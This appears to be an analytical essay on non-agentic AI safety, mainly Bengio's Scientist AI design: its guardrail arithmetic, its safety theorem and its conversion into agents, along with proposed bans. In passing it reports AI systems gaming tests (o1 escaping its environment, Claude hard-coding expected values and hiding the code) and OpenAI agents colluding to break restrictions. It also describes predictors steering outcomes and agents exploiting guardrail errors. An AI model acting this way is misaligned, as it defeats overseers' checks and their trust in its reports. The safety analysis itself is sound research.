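If published forecasts can sway an election, a program rewarded for their accuracy would learn to avoid forecasting 50%, because a close race is hard to predict. Forecasts of 10% and 90% would score equally well, so whatever led the program to pick one would largely decide the election, and the forecast would look equally accurate either way. Training only on past records removes the incentive to make the race lopsided, but somebody still has to choose which forecast to publish.

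Sometimes no forecast is correct. If drivers avoid a road when the predicted chance of a jam is above 50% and crowd onto it otherwise, the real chance might be 20% in the first case and 80% in the second. Even the best forecast, 50%, is then wrong by 30 percentage points.

### The first Scientist AI paper

The most detailed proposal for a non-agentic predictor comes from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI companies are taking a severe risk by building general-purpose agents. An agent trained by reinforcement learning may learn to protect itself and gather resources because these help with almost any goal. A model trained to imitate people may learn the same behavior from them.

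Their alternative, Scientist AI, would explain data instead of pursuing goals. It has a world model that generates theories and an inference machine that uses them to answer questions with probabilities. They list three uses: helping human scientists, helping to build more capable AI safely, and acting as a guardrail that predicts the harm of an agent's proposed action and blocks the action if the predicted harm exceeds a threshold.

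To deal with self-fulfilling forecasts, the 2025 paper suggests asking the system to predict what would happen in a world where it does not exist or has no influence. It also argues that more computing power would make the system safer by bringing it closer to the single best solution to its training objective.

Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, March 2026) describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances", meaning the actions available to a system. LawZero aims for high intelligence while limiting goal-directedness and affordances. A scaffold adds both by giving a model a goal and connecting it to actions.

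### Recording text as claims

The 2025 paper contains no equations. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, June 2026, revised July 2026) supplies the mathematics.

The design starts by changing the training data. A language model learns to continue the sentence "The Earth is" in whatever ways people do. Scientist AI would instead learn from two kinds of record, with a visible difference in syntax:

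- A factual record states a direct measurement, the output of a program that somebody has run, or a proven theorem.
- A communication act states that a particular source made a particular statement, with the date and place of publication.

The system records almost all ordinary text as a communication act, that is, as the fact that someone wrote it. For example, it records that the Flat Earth Society claimed in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. This record is true even though the claim is false. Likewise, if a web page contains the words "ignore previous instructions", the system records that the page contains them and does not treat them as an order.

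The predictor then learns to explain the records. When a source makes a claim, the predictor must include the claim's being true among the possible explanations and give it a probability. Suppose a delivery company's website claims that 95% of its parcels arrive on time. The chance that the site would advertise this figure is 95% if the claim is true and 60% if it is false. If the predictor starts at even odds, the advertisement raises the probability of the claim only to 61%. An independent survey that supports the claim, and is right nine times out of ten, then raises it to 93%. A hundred copies of the advertisement would add very little, because the company's wish for customers explains them all.

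A second component, the Explainer, suggests other statements that might help, such as "the haulier counts late parcels as lost". The predictor gives each a probability, and the system can average its answer over several sets of these statements. People can also read the statements to see how the system reached its answer.

The ideal result is the Bayesian posterior, the set of probabilities that a perfect reasoner would reach from the same starting assumptions and data. In symbols,

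P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

where P_0 is the prior, D_n is a fixed set of n records, and y is a statement whose probability the user wants, given x. One suggested prior favours causal models with short descriptions, much as Solomonoff's predictor favours short programs. No computer can calculate this posterior exactly for such a large range of statements, so a neural network has to approximate it. Bengio and colleagues call the posterior honest because its answers depend only on the prior, the data and the available theories, not on what an answer would cause. An honest answer in this sense can still be wrong.

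Mathematics and computing have plenty of factual records, but politics and psychology have hardly any, so a network might not learn what a factual statement means in those fields. Bengio expects that a predictor that had learned too little about a field would give uncertain answers, which would make it cautious. But the network might also learn that a "true" statement is whatever a careful encyclopedia would print, and its answers could then be confident but wrong where encyclopedias are wrong. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a question for experiments and suggest testing whether answers stay consistent across translations, paraphrases and contradictions.

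### Training without feedback from consequences

The central requirement is that training be consequence-invariant, which means roughly that no part of it may reward, penalise or select a predictor because of what its answers would cause. This rules out reinforcement learning on users' reactions. It also rules out releasing several versions and keeping the one whose forecasts come true most often, because that version may have made the world easier to predict.

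The predictor can still learn about consequences from records. For example, it can use records of what happened after a bank published a warning to estimate what would happen if the predictor published one. Developers can also add the effects of the predictor's past answers to the data for a later training run, but they must not use those effects to choose between versions of the predictor.

The formal definition uses symmetry. Let σ be any reshuffling of possible futures that leaves the past unchanged and preserves the probabilities in the prior. If Q is a predictor, σQ is the predictor that answers each question as Q would answer the reshuffled version. Training is consequence-invariant if, for every σ,

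Pr(σQ_new | σQ_old) = Pr(Q_new | Q_old)

and if the training objective gives Q and σQ the same score. For example, suppose that either of two candidates is equally likely to win next year. Two predictors are equally accurate, but releasing one would help the first candidate and releasing the other would help the second. If they are mirror images in every other way, training must treat them alike. An objective that preferred the first predictor because of who would win would break the symmetry.

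Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a random walk, in which a marker moves one step left or right along a line of whole numbers. Before each step, the predictor publishes the chance that the marker will move right. If the published figure is between 25% and 75%, it becomes the real chance, so every forecast in that range is correct.

A predictor could use this freedom to steer the marker toward 5, for example, by publishing 75% whenever the marker is to the left of 5, 25% whenever it is to the right, and 50% when it is at 5. In the long run, the marker would spend 78% of its time at 4, 5 or 6. Nobody could detect this by checking accuracy, because every forecast would be right.

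The rules of the walk are the same when left and right are swapped. A consequence-invariant predictor must respect that symmetry, so its forecasts at any position and at the mirror position must add up to 100%:

| Predictor | Forecast at −3 | Forecast at 0 | Forecast at 3 | Symmetric? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 50% | 50% | 50% | Yes |
| Steers to 5 | 75% | 75% | 75% | No |
| Steers to 0 | 75% | 50% | 25% | Yes |

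The condition rules out steering to 5 but not steering to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. In a variation, the positions form a ring and the starting point is random, so no position is special and the condition rules out steering to any of them. In general, the protection depends on how many symmetries there are and whether the system's language can express them. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat but do not analyse it.

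The real world has fewer obvious symmetries than a line of numbers. For example, a future in which the predictor has more computers is not the mirror image of one in which it has fewer, so the formal condition may do little to stop the predictor from steering towards more computers. The informal ban on feedback from consequences would still apply, and the paper argues that a typical violation of the ban would also violate the formal condition. How closely the ban and the condition match is still an open question.

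These conditions apply to training, not to the finished network. An untrained network will almost certainly break the symmetry by making lopsided errors, and a partly trained one may too. By the paper's own account, outsiders would find it hard to check the condition from a system's answers.

### The guardrail's arithmetic

In the 2026 design, a scaffold sits between the predictor and the outside world. Before releasing an answer or allowing an action, it queries the predictor for the probability that doing so would cause a specified harm. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes to install a software patch, and the scaffold compares the predicted consequences with a safety threshold before allowing or blocking the installation.

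For the predictor's own answers, the guardrail withholds an answer if

logit P(harm | release) − logit P(harm | withhold) ≥ α

where α is the threshold and logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. This measures the relative increase in the odds. If α is 0.5, the rule blocks an answer that raises the chance of harm from 1% to 2%, an increase of 0.70. It allows one that raises the chance from 50% to 60%, an increase of only 0.41, although that answer adds ten times as many percentage points of risk. Designers would therefore have to choose the threshold with the background risk in mind.

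Small risks can also add up. Suppose each of 100 answers raises the log-odds of the same harm by 0.1. Each passes the test, but if the effects add, they raise the chance of harm from 0.1% to 96%. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest giving the whole system a risk budget to divide among the answers, but they leave the details for later. The rule also depends on withholding an answer being the safe choice, but a medical system that stays silent may leave a patient untreated.

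The scaffold also handles self-fulfilling forecasts. For each possible forecast, it can query the predictor about what would happen if that forecast were published. In the election example, these queries would show that 10%, 50% and 90% would each be correct if published. The scaffold must then either publish nothing or choose by a written rule that people can inspect, such as picking the forecast with the lowest predicted harm. The choice is still political, but it no longer depends on how the network happens to break a tie.

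### The chance of a dangerous predictor

Even with a good objective, training might by accident produce a predictor that causes harm. Such a predictor could behave as though it had a hidden goal, for instance by rating dangerous actions as safe whenever they helped it gain influence. The main safety theorem limits the probability of this at every stage of training:

Pr(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

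A predictor is "dangerous" if using it, even behind its guardrail, raises the odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit. If randomly initialised networks were sorted into narrow bands by their scores on the training objective, R would be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

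The proof is only a few lines long because the theorem assumes that a suitable C exists. Showing that C and R are both small is difficult. The argument for a small C is that consequence-invariant training contains no signal pointing towards dangerous predictors, so only accidental correlations could make them more common. The argument for a small R is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, a chatbot can seriously harm 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approves 100 replies to each of them. If one predictor in 100 made each error and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^(−20,000).

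The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. If a predictor had learned one wrong rule, such as "flattery never does harm", it might approve all 10,000 replies for the same reason. If one predictor in 100 had learned that rule, the share of dangerous predictors would be 1%. Neural networks generalise from one case to similar ones, so related errors seem more realistic than independent ones. Bengio and colleagues present the calculation only as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence. They also accept that dangerous predictors could be much more common if training happened to penalise the harmful errors only slightly.

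Nobody can currently calculate C or R. Researchers could search for dangerous predictors among networks with similar scores. Finding many would refute a claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it. The networks that matter most, those that predict well, are also hard to sample, because a randomly initialised network almost never predicts as well as a trained one.

A simpler result in the paper's appendix does not require C to be small. With enough computing, the predictor approaches the Bayesian posterior, so the system will be safe in the limit if the posterior is safe behind the guardrail. The result does not cover how dangerous the predictor might be before it gets that close.

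The theorem also measures risk by the posterior's own estimate, so it offers no protection against a hazard that the data do not reveal. It assumes that nobody has chosen the data or the prior to cause harm. It doesn't cover misuse by people, errors from too little data or computing, or interactions between several predictors. The paper sets out what converting text into records must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. It also leaves the safety of agents built on the predictor to future work, and its abstract states that the guarantees "do not preclude" using the predictor in an agentic system.

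Another problem is eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it has learned when its answers may not reflect it. The Explainer helps by putting some of the reasoning into sentences, but a network might hold information that it can't express in words. Bengio and colleagues consider this problem only partly solved.

### When predictions become moves

A sceptic might object that predictors and agents differ only in label. Suppose a network learns to classify chess moves as winning or losing. Its outputs are true or false statements about chess. If someone plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning, the network becomes a chess player. Nothing inside it has changed, so it seems odd to say it has gone from safe to dangerous.

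Bengio's side answers that training on truth produces a different network from training on outcomes. For example, a move that sets a trap might lose against perfect play but usually win against beginners. A network trained to judge moves under perfect play will learn to classify that move as losing, while a network trained by RL to beat beginners will learn to play it. If a bug in the program awarded a win whenever a player's clock froze, RL could also teach the network to freeze the clock, whereas training on correct labels would not reward doing so.

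This is a good answer to the worry about hidden goals, but it does not make the network hard to convert into an agent. Someone could use an accurate predictor to find the move most likely to beat this particular beginner, which would be the trap, or to confirm that freezing the clock would produce a win. The goal is now in the question and the loop, where people can read it, but a program that acts on the answers can still do harm.

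Scientist AI could also be turned into an agent by using it as a language model. Bengio and colleagues want it to keep a language model's abilities, and they show how to recover next-word probabilities from it. For any unfinished sentence, a user could ask how likely each possible next word is. Someone with unrestricted access could therefore use it to continue text and run the ReAct loop, as with PaLM. The guardrail could block harmful requests, but anyone with the weights could remove it.

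### From guardrail to agent

In an interview recorded for the 80,000 Hours podcast on 16 April 2026, 14 months after the first paper, Bengio described an agent as the next step after the guardrail. Bengio (2025) had already spoken of a possible path to safe agents that starts with non-agentic AI, in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*. Bengio told the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, that earlier presentations had focused heavily on the non-agentic predictor and "could have been better".

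The conversion would work by asking the predictor how likely each possible action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. With a guardrail added, the core might look like this:

```
allowed = [a for a in actions if p_harm(a, seen) < limit]
best    = max(allowed, key=lambda a: p_both_goals(a, seen))
```

This closely resembles the van program, which picked the route with the highest chance of on-time delivery. It also resembles Hutter's step from Solomonoff's predictor to AIXI, except that a question about goals replaces the numerical reward.

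The limit matters even though the question already mentions safety. Suppose an agent has to fix a fault in a company's software, and that success and harm are independent:

| Action | Fault fixed | No harm | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install the patch now | 90% | 95% | 85.5% |
| Test the patch first | 85% | 99.5% | 84.6% |
| Do nothing | 0% | 99% | 0% |

Installing the patch at once scores better on the combined question, because a slightly better chance of success outweighs a tenfold increase in the chance of harm. If the chance of harm is limited to 1%, the agent tests the patch first.

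Bengio noted that even the guardrail is agentic in a limited sense, because it decides whether to let something happen, with the goal of avoiding harm. When it screens a stream of proposed actions, it repeatedly observes, chooses and acts towards that goal. Scientist AI's developers have therefore planned a simple conversion from predictor to agent since the first paper. The new agent would extend that conversion from blocking actions to choosing them.

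Wiblin objected that turning such an oracle into an agent would be too easy. Bengio agreed that the agent would work much as Wiblin described, but expected it to keep some of the predictor's safety properties. The main threat is that a capable agent will find harmful actions that the guardrail wrongly approves. Suppose the guardrail mistakenly approves one harmful action in 10,000. If the agent tries 10,000 different harmful actions and the errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that the guardrail approves at least one. With 100,000, it is almost certain. Ha and Schmidhuber's controller similarly exploited errors in its imagined game.

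Bengio proposes using one network as both the agent and the guardrail, and controlling how it learns each job. The network would also estimate how reliable its own answers are. Training would keep the agent away from actions whose risk the network can't judge well, and the guardrail would reject them. Bengio accepts that no imperfect guardrail can withstand an agent trained specifically to defeat it.

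However, this solution doesn't help with the first planned use of Scientist AI, as a guardrail for agents that other companies have trained, because LawZero would not control that training. An outside agent may learn from past refusals which actions the guardrail approves, even if nobody intends to train it against the guardrail. The self-assessment of reliability could still help, but only if it stays accurate for the unusual actions the agent finds.

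### Could it learn enough without acting?

Gwern's argument that systems learn more by experimenting applies to Scientist AI too. Bengio replies, as Karnofsky did in 2012, that a predictor can identify useful experiments without running them, by estimating how much each would reduce uncertainty. For example, if two theories are equally likely and both predict the same result, the experiment gives no information about which is right. If they predict opposite results and the measurement is reliable, it gives one bit, enough to settle the question. A scaffold could propose the most informative experiment that the guardrail considers safe.

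Practical skill may be harder to acquire. Wiblin pointed out that earlier language models knew a great deal but struggled to use a web page. Bengio would train the predictor on records of what agents did and what happened next, and these records can come from other agents. Dreamer 4 learned much of what it needed from recordings, but its final gains came from reinforcement learning inside its world model. Scientist AI's predictor must not be trained that way.

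An agent built on Scientist AI could learn from its own mistakes if its developers added them to the records and retrained it. According to the 2026 paper, training the predictor directly on feedback from its own actions would bring back the pressure to pursue outcomes, which the design is meant to remove. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex improved through that kind of feedback. Bengio still expects Scientist AI to be at least as capable as current models because it would reason more carefully about causes.

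### Plans and evidence

LawZero has yet to show a working Scientist AI. It plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for models such as Claude and Gemini, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026. On 25 November 2026, LawZero's research page listed no tests of Scientist AI and no paper on the agentic version. This is weak evidence that none exist, because the page also omitted the June paper. The experiments it did list used existing models. One found that models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity.

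Bengio outlined two kinds of test in April. In the first, LawZero would train small models, with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, from scratch on the new kind of data and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. In the second, it would continue training a larger existing model with the new objective and measure whether deception falls as training proceeds. The second is much cheaper but lacks the mathematical guarantees, which require starting from scratch. A model that had already learned to imitate people might keep some of their goals.

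These comparisons have already run into a practical problem. Bengio said that most open-weight models score lower on standard tests after even a little further training of any kind, probably because their developers had tuned them to the tests. A lower score would therefore not show that the new objective had made a model less capable.

Money is another obstacle. In April, LawZero had raised about $35 million from donors and hoped for hundreds of millions from governments. Bengio considered that enough for a proof of concept, but estimated that training a full-scale model from scratch would take billions. Using a guardrail as capable as the agent it checks would also mean training two large models instead of one. Bengio thought the guardrail could be smaller than the agent because it only has to predict harm, but he thought the agent would need about as much computing as the best models of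 its time.

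## What the record implies for non-agentic safety proposals

Proposals to keep AI non-agentic usually combine four claims: that a predictor can do what an agent can, that it will remain a predictor, that an agent built on an honest predictor is safer than one trained by RL, and that the predictor is useful before anyone turns it into an agent. Any of these can fail without the others. A guardrail is worth having even if every predictor becomes an agent within a month, but a plan to get the benefits of AI from oracles alone requires predictors that are highly capable and remain predictors.

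### Can a predictor do what an agent can?

On tasks that only require an answer, predictors are closer to agents in ability than their test scores suggest. RL raised R1-Zero's score on a mathematics exam from 15.6% to 77.9%. If every question were equally hard, the original predictor could have reached the same score with nine attempts at each question and a checker to pick out a correct answer. Real questions vary in difficulty, so it would need more attempts, but Yue and colleagues found that predictors overtook their RL-trained versions when both made hundreds of attempts. Generating hundreds of answers and showing a person one that passes the check does not turn a predictor into an agent.

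Actions are harder to repeat. The courier firm can ask for nine routes, but the van can drive only one. SIMA 2, which its developers trained to act, came close to human players on video-game tasks where ordinary Gemini models did badly. Predictors that learn from people also inherit people's limits. AlphaGo Zero overtook a Go network trained on human games after less than a day of playing against itself.

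The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that people could do without most of what agents add. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep The Future Human* (2025), Aguirre points out that narrow systems for speech, images and scientific prediction are already superhuman, and that human scientists using them could make rapid progress. Cures would come later than with AGI, which Aguirre accepts as a real drawback. Weather forecasting and protein design support this argument, since both advanced quickly while people made all the decisions. Recent mathematics is evidence against it, because a large team of agents, rather than an oracle, solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

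A stronger objection is that ability and agency come from the same training. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. Its examples include OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected values directly. Users reported that Claude also hid this code in other files.

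Both models had been trained with RL, so the examples are evidence about the effects of training on outcomes, not of training to predict accurately. This helps a proposal like Scientist AI only if prediction alone can reach the same level of ability, and no pure predictor has yet done so on long tasks in unfamiliar environments.

### Will a powerful predictor stay unconverted?

If nobody restricts a predictive model, it will almost certainly be turned into an agent. Six of the seven predictors in the table of lags were used to run an agent within a month. Reliable use took far longer, so a predictor may remain a poor agent for a year or two, but this delay lasts only until someone improves the model.

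If outsiders want to turn a company's predictive model into an agent, the company can slow them by withholding the weights, which prevents them from training the model with RL, and by capping the number of queries each account can make. If an agent needs 50 queries for each job, a cap of 200 a day would be enough for most human users but would limit the agent to four jobs. Customers could get around the cap by opening more accounts, though the company might notice.

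These measures do not restrain the company itself, which is now the party most likely to turn its model into an agent. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that developers build agents because users want them and investors are excited by them. A company that keeps a predictor behind an interface for safety reasons can change its mind when a competitor releases an agent.

Access limits are useless for a model whose weights are public, such as V3-Base, the pure predictor that DeepSeek trained into R1. Nobody can recall copies already downloaded. Keep The Future Human warns that people can remove most safety measures from an open model and generally do, so it calls for strong restrictions on what developers may release.

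### Would the law count a scaffold?

Aguirre would add a legal prohibition on AGI, which Keep The Future Human defines as a system that combines high autonomy, meaning independence of action, with high generality and high intelligence. The prohibition would last until somebody can guarantee that such systems are secure. It would still allow a bidding bot, which is autonomous but narrow; AlphaGo, which is capable but narrow; and "passive oracles", which are intelligent and general but do not act.

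A scaffold supplies the autonomy that a permitted oracle lacks. If someone runs the oracle in an unsupervised loop, the resulting system falls under Aguirre's prohibition, even though the weights are the same. The rule would be difficult to enforce. Keep The Future Human proposes measures that include tracking computing power, capping it by law and in hardware, and making developers of highly autonomous systems strictly liable for harm. But writing a hundred-line scaffold requires no training run, so tracking computing power would not detect the agent until somebody ran it on a large scale. Whoever wrote the scaffold would be liable, but only after the agent had caused harm.

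*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from a system's capability. If that is right, testing a model cannot establish how autonomous it will be in use. Inspectors would have to examine each product to see who approves what.

Aguirre asks for something of this kind, requiring that people make the key decisions and that any autonomous part have a guarantee, meaning a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it. Scaffolds are better suited to guarantees than neural networks because they are ordinary code. A programmer might prove that a scaffold never sends a command without approval. The proof would not show that the person clicking "approve" had read the command, and it would no longer apply if somebody deleted the approval step.

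The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in the US Congress on 23 September 2026, defines the systems it targets by ability rather than agency. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill covers any system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities matching or exceeding human ones across a broad range of tasks, as well as any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

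The words "easily be modified" could make the ban apply to a predictor before anyone has written a scaffold for it. A regulator who had tested GPT-4 in the game Crafter with one question per move instead of nine would have badly underestimated it. A better scaffold could turn a legal model into an illegal one months after its release. It is less clear whether "easily" includes RL, which takes a small share of a large company's computing power but is beyond most other people's means.

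The bill also bans systems with any one of six "precursor" traits. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion article against the bill, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even internally. One trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists others, including the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. A predictor that never acts could have several of these traits. A language model has some capacity to deceive if it can continue a text the way a skilled liar would.

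Applied to five kinds of system, the two proposals would have roughly these results:

| System | *Keep The Future Human* | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Permits | Permits |
| Oracle that equals people at most tasks | Permits, with safeguards | Bans |
| The same oracle in a loop, with a person making the key decisions | Permits, with safeguards | Bans |
| The same oracle in an unsupervised loop | Prohibits | Bans |
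| Less general agent that automates AI research | Depends on how general it is | Bans |

The Act therefore does not exempt developers who choose a non-agentic design. If Scientist AI became as capable as its developers hope, the Act would probably ban it too.

Reason objects that the sponsors said current models can hack into computers and automate research, so the bill would outlaw systems already in use. That seems right on the quoted wording. The sponsors might not mind, since the bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before starting work and get approval before public deployment.

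*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* argues that a ban must apply before any harm occurs and must use precise thresholds, as nuclear treaties did when they banned specific precursors. The precursor traits would allow early action, but terms like "greatly" and "easily" are not precise. Caps on computing power are precise but don't cover the scaffold that turns a model into an agent. No proposal considered here has a threshold that is easy to measure and also detects when a predictive model is turned into an agent.

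The bill is also unlikely to become law soon. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that it was unlikely to pass in that Congress, though some employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. Casar has since suggested a narrower bill against AI that improves itself. Common Dreams reports that under a competing proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, organisations would still use agents, and a federal agency would write voluntary guidelines for deploying them safely.

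National laws would leave developers abroad free to convert their models into agents. Scher (2025) proposes a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it now, but acknowledges that they lack the political will and that new development methods could weaken the treaty. A cheaper way to turn existing predictors into agents would be one such method.

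### Is an agent built on an honest predictor safer?

Scaffolded agency is easier to inspect than agency trained with RL. The prompt states the goal, the code lists the permitted actions, and a log can record every plan before the program carries it out. An engineer can change the goal by editing a sentence. After RL, whatever the agent has learned to pursue is encoded in billions of weights, which engineers cannot read in the same way. An honest predictor was also never rewarded for getting results, so its training gives it no reason to fake a passing test.

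Reading the scaffold helps little with most current agents, because developers have already trained the underlying models with RL. The scaffold shows the instructions but not what the model learned to do with them. Even a pure predictor's written plan may be a poor guide to its choices. A later study of ReAct on household tasks found that the content of the model's written thoughts contributed little to its success.

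Readable text also helps only if someone reads it in time. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes an incident in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents reached the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. The published examples are in plain English (one reads "We should obey collective"), but OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

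An honest predictor can also lead to harmful plans even when its predictions are correct. Suppose the courier firm's program can make phone calls as well as send vans, and searches for the plan most likely to deliver a parcel on time. Falsely reporting a gas leak on the coast road would clear the traffic, so the predictor would correctly give that plan a high chance of success. The fault lies in the question, which covered only the parcel's delivery. Bengio's design adds a second question about harm, but somebody still has to specify which harms count.

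A stronger search also finds more of the predictor's errors. Suppose several plans are equally good, and the predictor's estimate of each has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the best-looking of ten plans will seem about 1.5 points better than it is, and the best-looking of a million will seem about 4.9 points better. This happens even if the predictor is honest, because the program selects the plans with the most favourable errors.

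Designers could limit the search by having the program choose at random from the best 1% of plans that a person might plausibly suggest, instead of taking the top plan. If people would suggest a catastrophic plan once in 100,000 times, this rule raises the risk to at most one in 1,000, however badly the predictor misjudges such plans. But it also makes the agent weaker, so owners in a competitive market would be tempted to loosen the limit or remove it.

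It is plausible that an agent built on an honest predictor is safer than an equally capable one trained by RL when the agent compares a few ordinary plans, but there is no evidence yet for agents that search very widely. Nobody has yet compared capable agents of the two kinds. The scaffolded agents of 2023 did little damage, partly because they rarely completed their tasks.

### What a lead is worth

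The best-supported claim is that a predictor can be useful before anyone turns it into an agent. GraphCast forecasts the weather without controlling anything, and AlphaFold 2 helps people design proteins. It is harder to tell whether the time before conversion is long enough to make the world safer.

The table compares three leads with the growth in agents' 50% time horizon, if it doubles every five months, and with work that took about as long:

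| Lead | Growth in time horizon | Comparable work |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 7% | OpenAI's pause in RL on its latest models to add security and monitoring |
| Ten months | 4 times | DeepMind's work from a Go move predictor to beating a professional |
| 25 months | 32 times | LawZero's first products, due at least a year and a half after its founding |

A lead of weeks is therefore enough to install safeguards that already exist. Ten months is enough for a well-funded team to finish a project whose methods are mostly known, but probably not to develop a new kind of guardrail. Laws can take longer than any of these leads.

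Even a short lead can help a guardrail. A guardrail built on the newest predictor can forecast better than most working agents if they still depend on models from ten months earlier. That advantage disappears when a company trains its predictor to act before releasing it, because the agent and the guardrail then become available at the same time. The guardrail can still help, but it has to judge an agent as capable as itself.

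The value of a research aid's lead depends on what people ask it. A predictor that suggests better experiments will speed up work on stronger AI as readily as work on safety. OpenAI's staff were already using agents heavily for AI research by August 2026, so a purely predictive assistant would have to offer something those agents do not, such as more trustworthy answers.

### The planning overhang

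Non-agentic AI could arguably make matters worse. If separate forecasting and planning systems already exist when the first competent agent is built, it could consult them from its first day. People would then have missed the period in which agents were weak and their visible mistakes gave warning. This is a planning overhang, by analogy with a hardware overhang, in which cheap computers accumulate before anyone has the program that can use them. The concern resembles Zvi Mowshowitz's worry about an agent overhang, but it is about separate forecasting and planning systems.

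According to this argument, a better planner may also help agents more than people. Raising a predictor from slightly below human level to human level helps people little, because they can already plan that well, but it gives an agent a skill it would otherwise lack. Some people conclude that researchers should speed up work on agents and slow down work on planning tools.

So far, little overhang has built up for language models because people have tried to turn each one into an agent almost immediately. RL seems to have made the 50% time horizon grow faster but did not produce a sudden jump from useless agents to excellent ones. Deliberately speeding up agent development would therefore give little extra warning and bring dangerous agents sooner.

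Opponents of the argument also point out that people can use better predictors for defence, such as finding security flaws or checking an agent's plans. If predictors are easier to align than RL-trained agents, an agent with a strong predictor at its core may be safer than a weaker agent that learned everything from reward. This second point depends on the untested claim about honest predictors.

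The overhang would become a serious problem if a ban on agents held for a while but didn't restrict predictors. Suppose the ban lasts three years and predictors improve enough in that time to double the potential time horizon every seven months. When the ban ends, the horizon could rise 35-fold, from 12 hours to more than 400 (about ten working weeks), in the time it takes to convert a predictor into an agent. Unlike a rule against scaffolds alone, Aguirre's caps on computing and the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would reduce this risk because they would also slow predictors.

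### How the forecasts from 2011 to 2019 turned out

Karnofsky, Gwern and Drexler mostly gave no dates, so scoring their forecasts takes some judgement:

| Forecast | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Karnofsky: AGI will be a tool by default | Doubtful. GPT-3 began as a tool, but companies now train leading models to act before release |
| Karnofsky: people will hand over control only when very confident that it is safe | Wrong for AutoGPT and OpenAI's research agents |
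| Karnofsky: developers will copy how people predict instead of using trial and error | Half right. Predicting human text came first, and RL followed |
| Gwern: agents will replace tools where human review slows the work | Right for recommendations and much of programming |
| Gwern: choosing what to learn from makes systems better | Mostly right, though RL made AlphaGo's move predictor a worse guide for its search |
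| Drexler: specialised systems will cover most tasks before a general agent does | Mostly wrong. General models now write code, browse the web and play games |
| Drexler: AI will speed up AI research through bounded tasks that people assign | Right so far |

Karnofsky was mainly wrong about how people would behave. The separation between calculating and acting was as simple as Karnofsky described, which made it easy for users to remove. Tallinn predicted this better. But most of the users who acted hastily risked little, and Karnofsky's expectation may still hold where errors kill people or where regulators must approve a system first.

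Gwern did best, partly because the economic argument also explains exceptions such as protein design, where slow laboratory tests matter more than human review. People still review work in programming and research too, and people at OpenAI still step in during many of the longer tasks.

Drexler was right about AI research, but people and companies combined the bounded services by writing code to connect them, as his critics had predicted.

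### Which proposals survive which lag

If conversion takes weeks, a proposal fails when its safety depends on a published predictor remaining a tool. Karnofsky's default tools and Aguirre's passive oracles fail this way unless the owner controls access and the law restrains the owner. The counterfactual oracle has the same problem because its readers could add a loop. A guardrail assumes that agents exist, so it remains viable even if conversion takes only weeks, provided it is ready before the agent arrives.

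During a lag of about ten months, developers could also adapt a guardrail to a new generation of agents, and researchers could study the unconverted predictor to look for weaknesses in its successor. They would need early access, because if a company delays publication, part of the lag passes before anyone outside can start.

New laws or a treaty could be completed after a dangerous predictor appears only if turning it into an agent took several years. None of the seven predictors took that long to drive an agent. The Atari frame predictor took the longest to reach competitive use, but it needed a new kind of model that later researchers can copy. Legal limits would therefore have to be in force before a dangerous predictor exists.

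Bengio's plan includes converting a predictive model into an agent, so it does not depend on a lag before conversion. The agent needs a guardrail that withstands a capable search, and it must perform well enough that people choose it over agents trained by RL. LawZero has not yet published tests of either the guardrail or the agent's performance.
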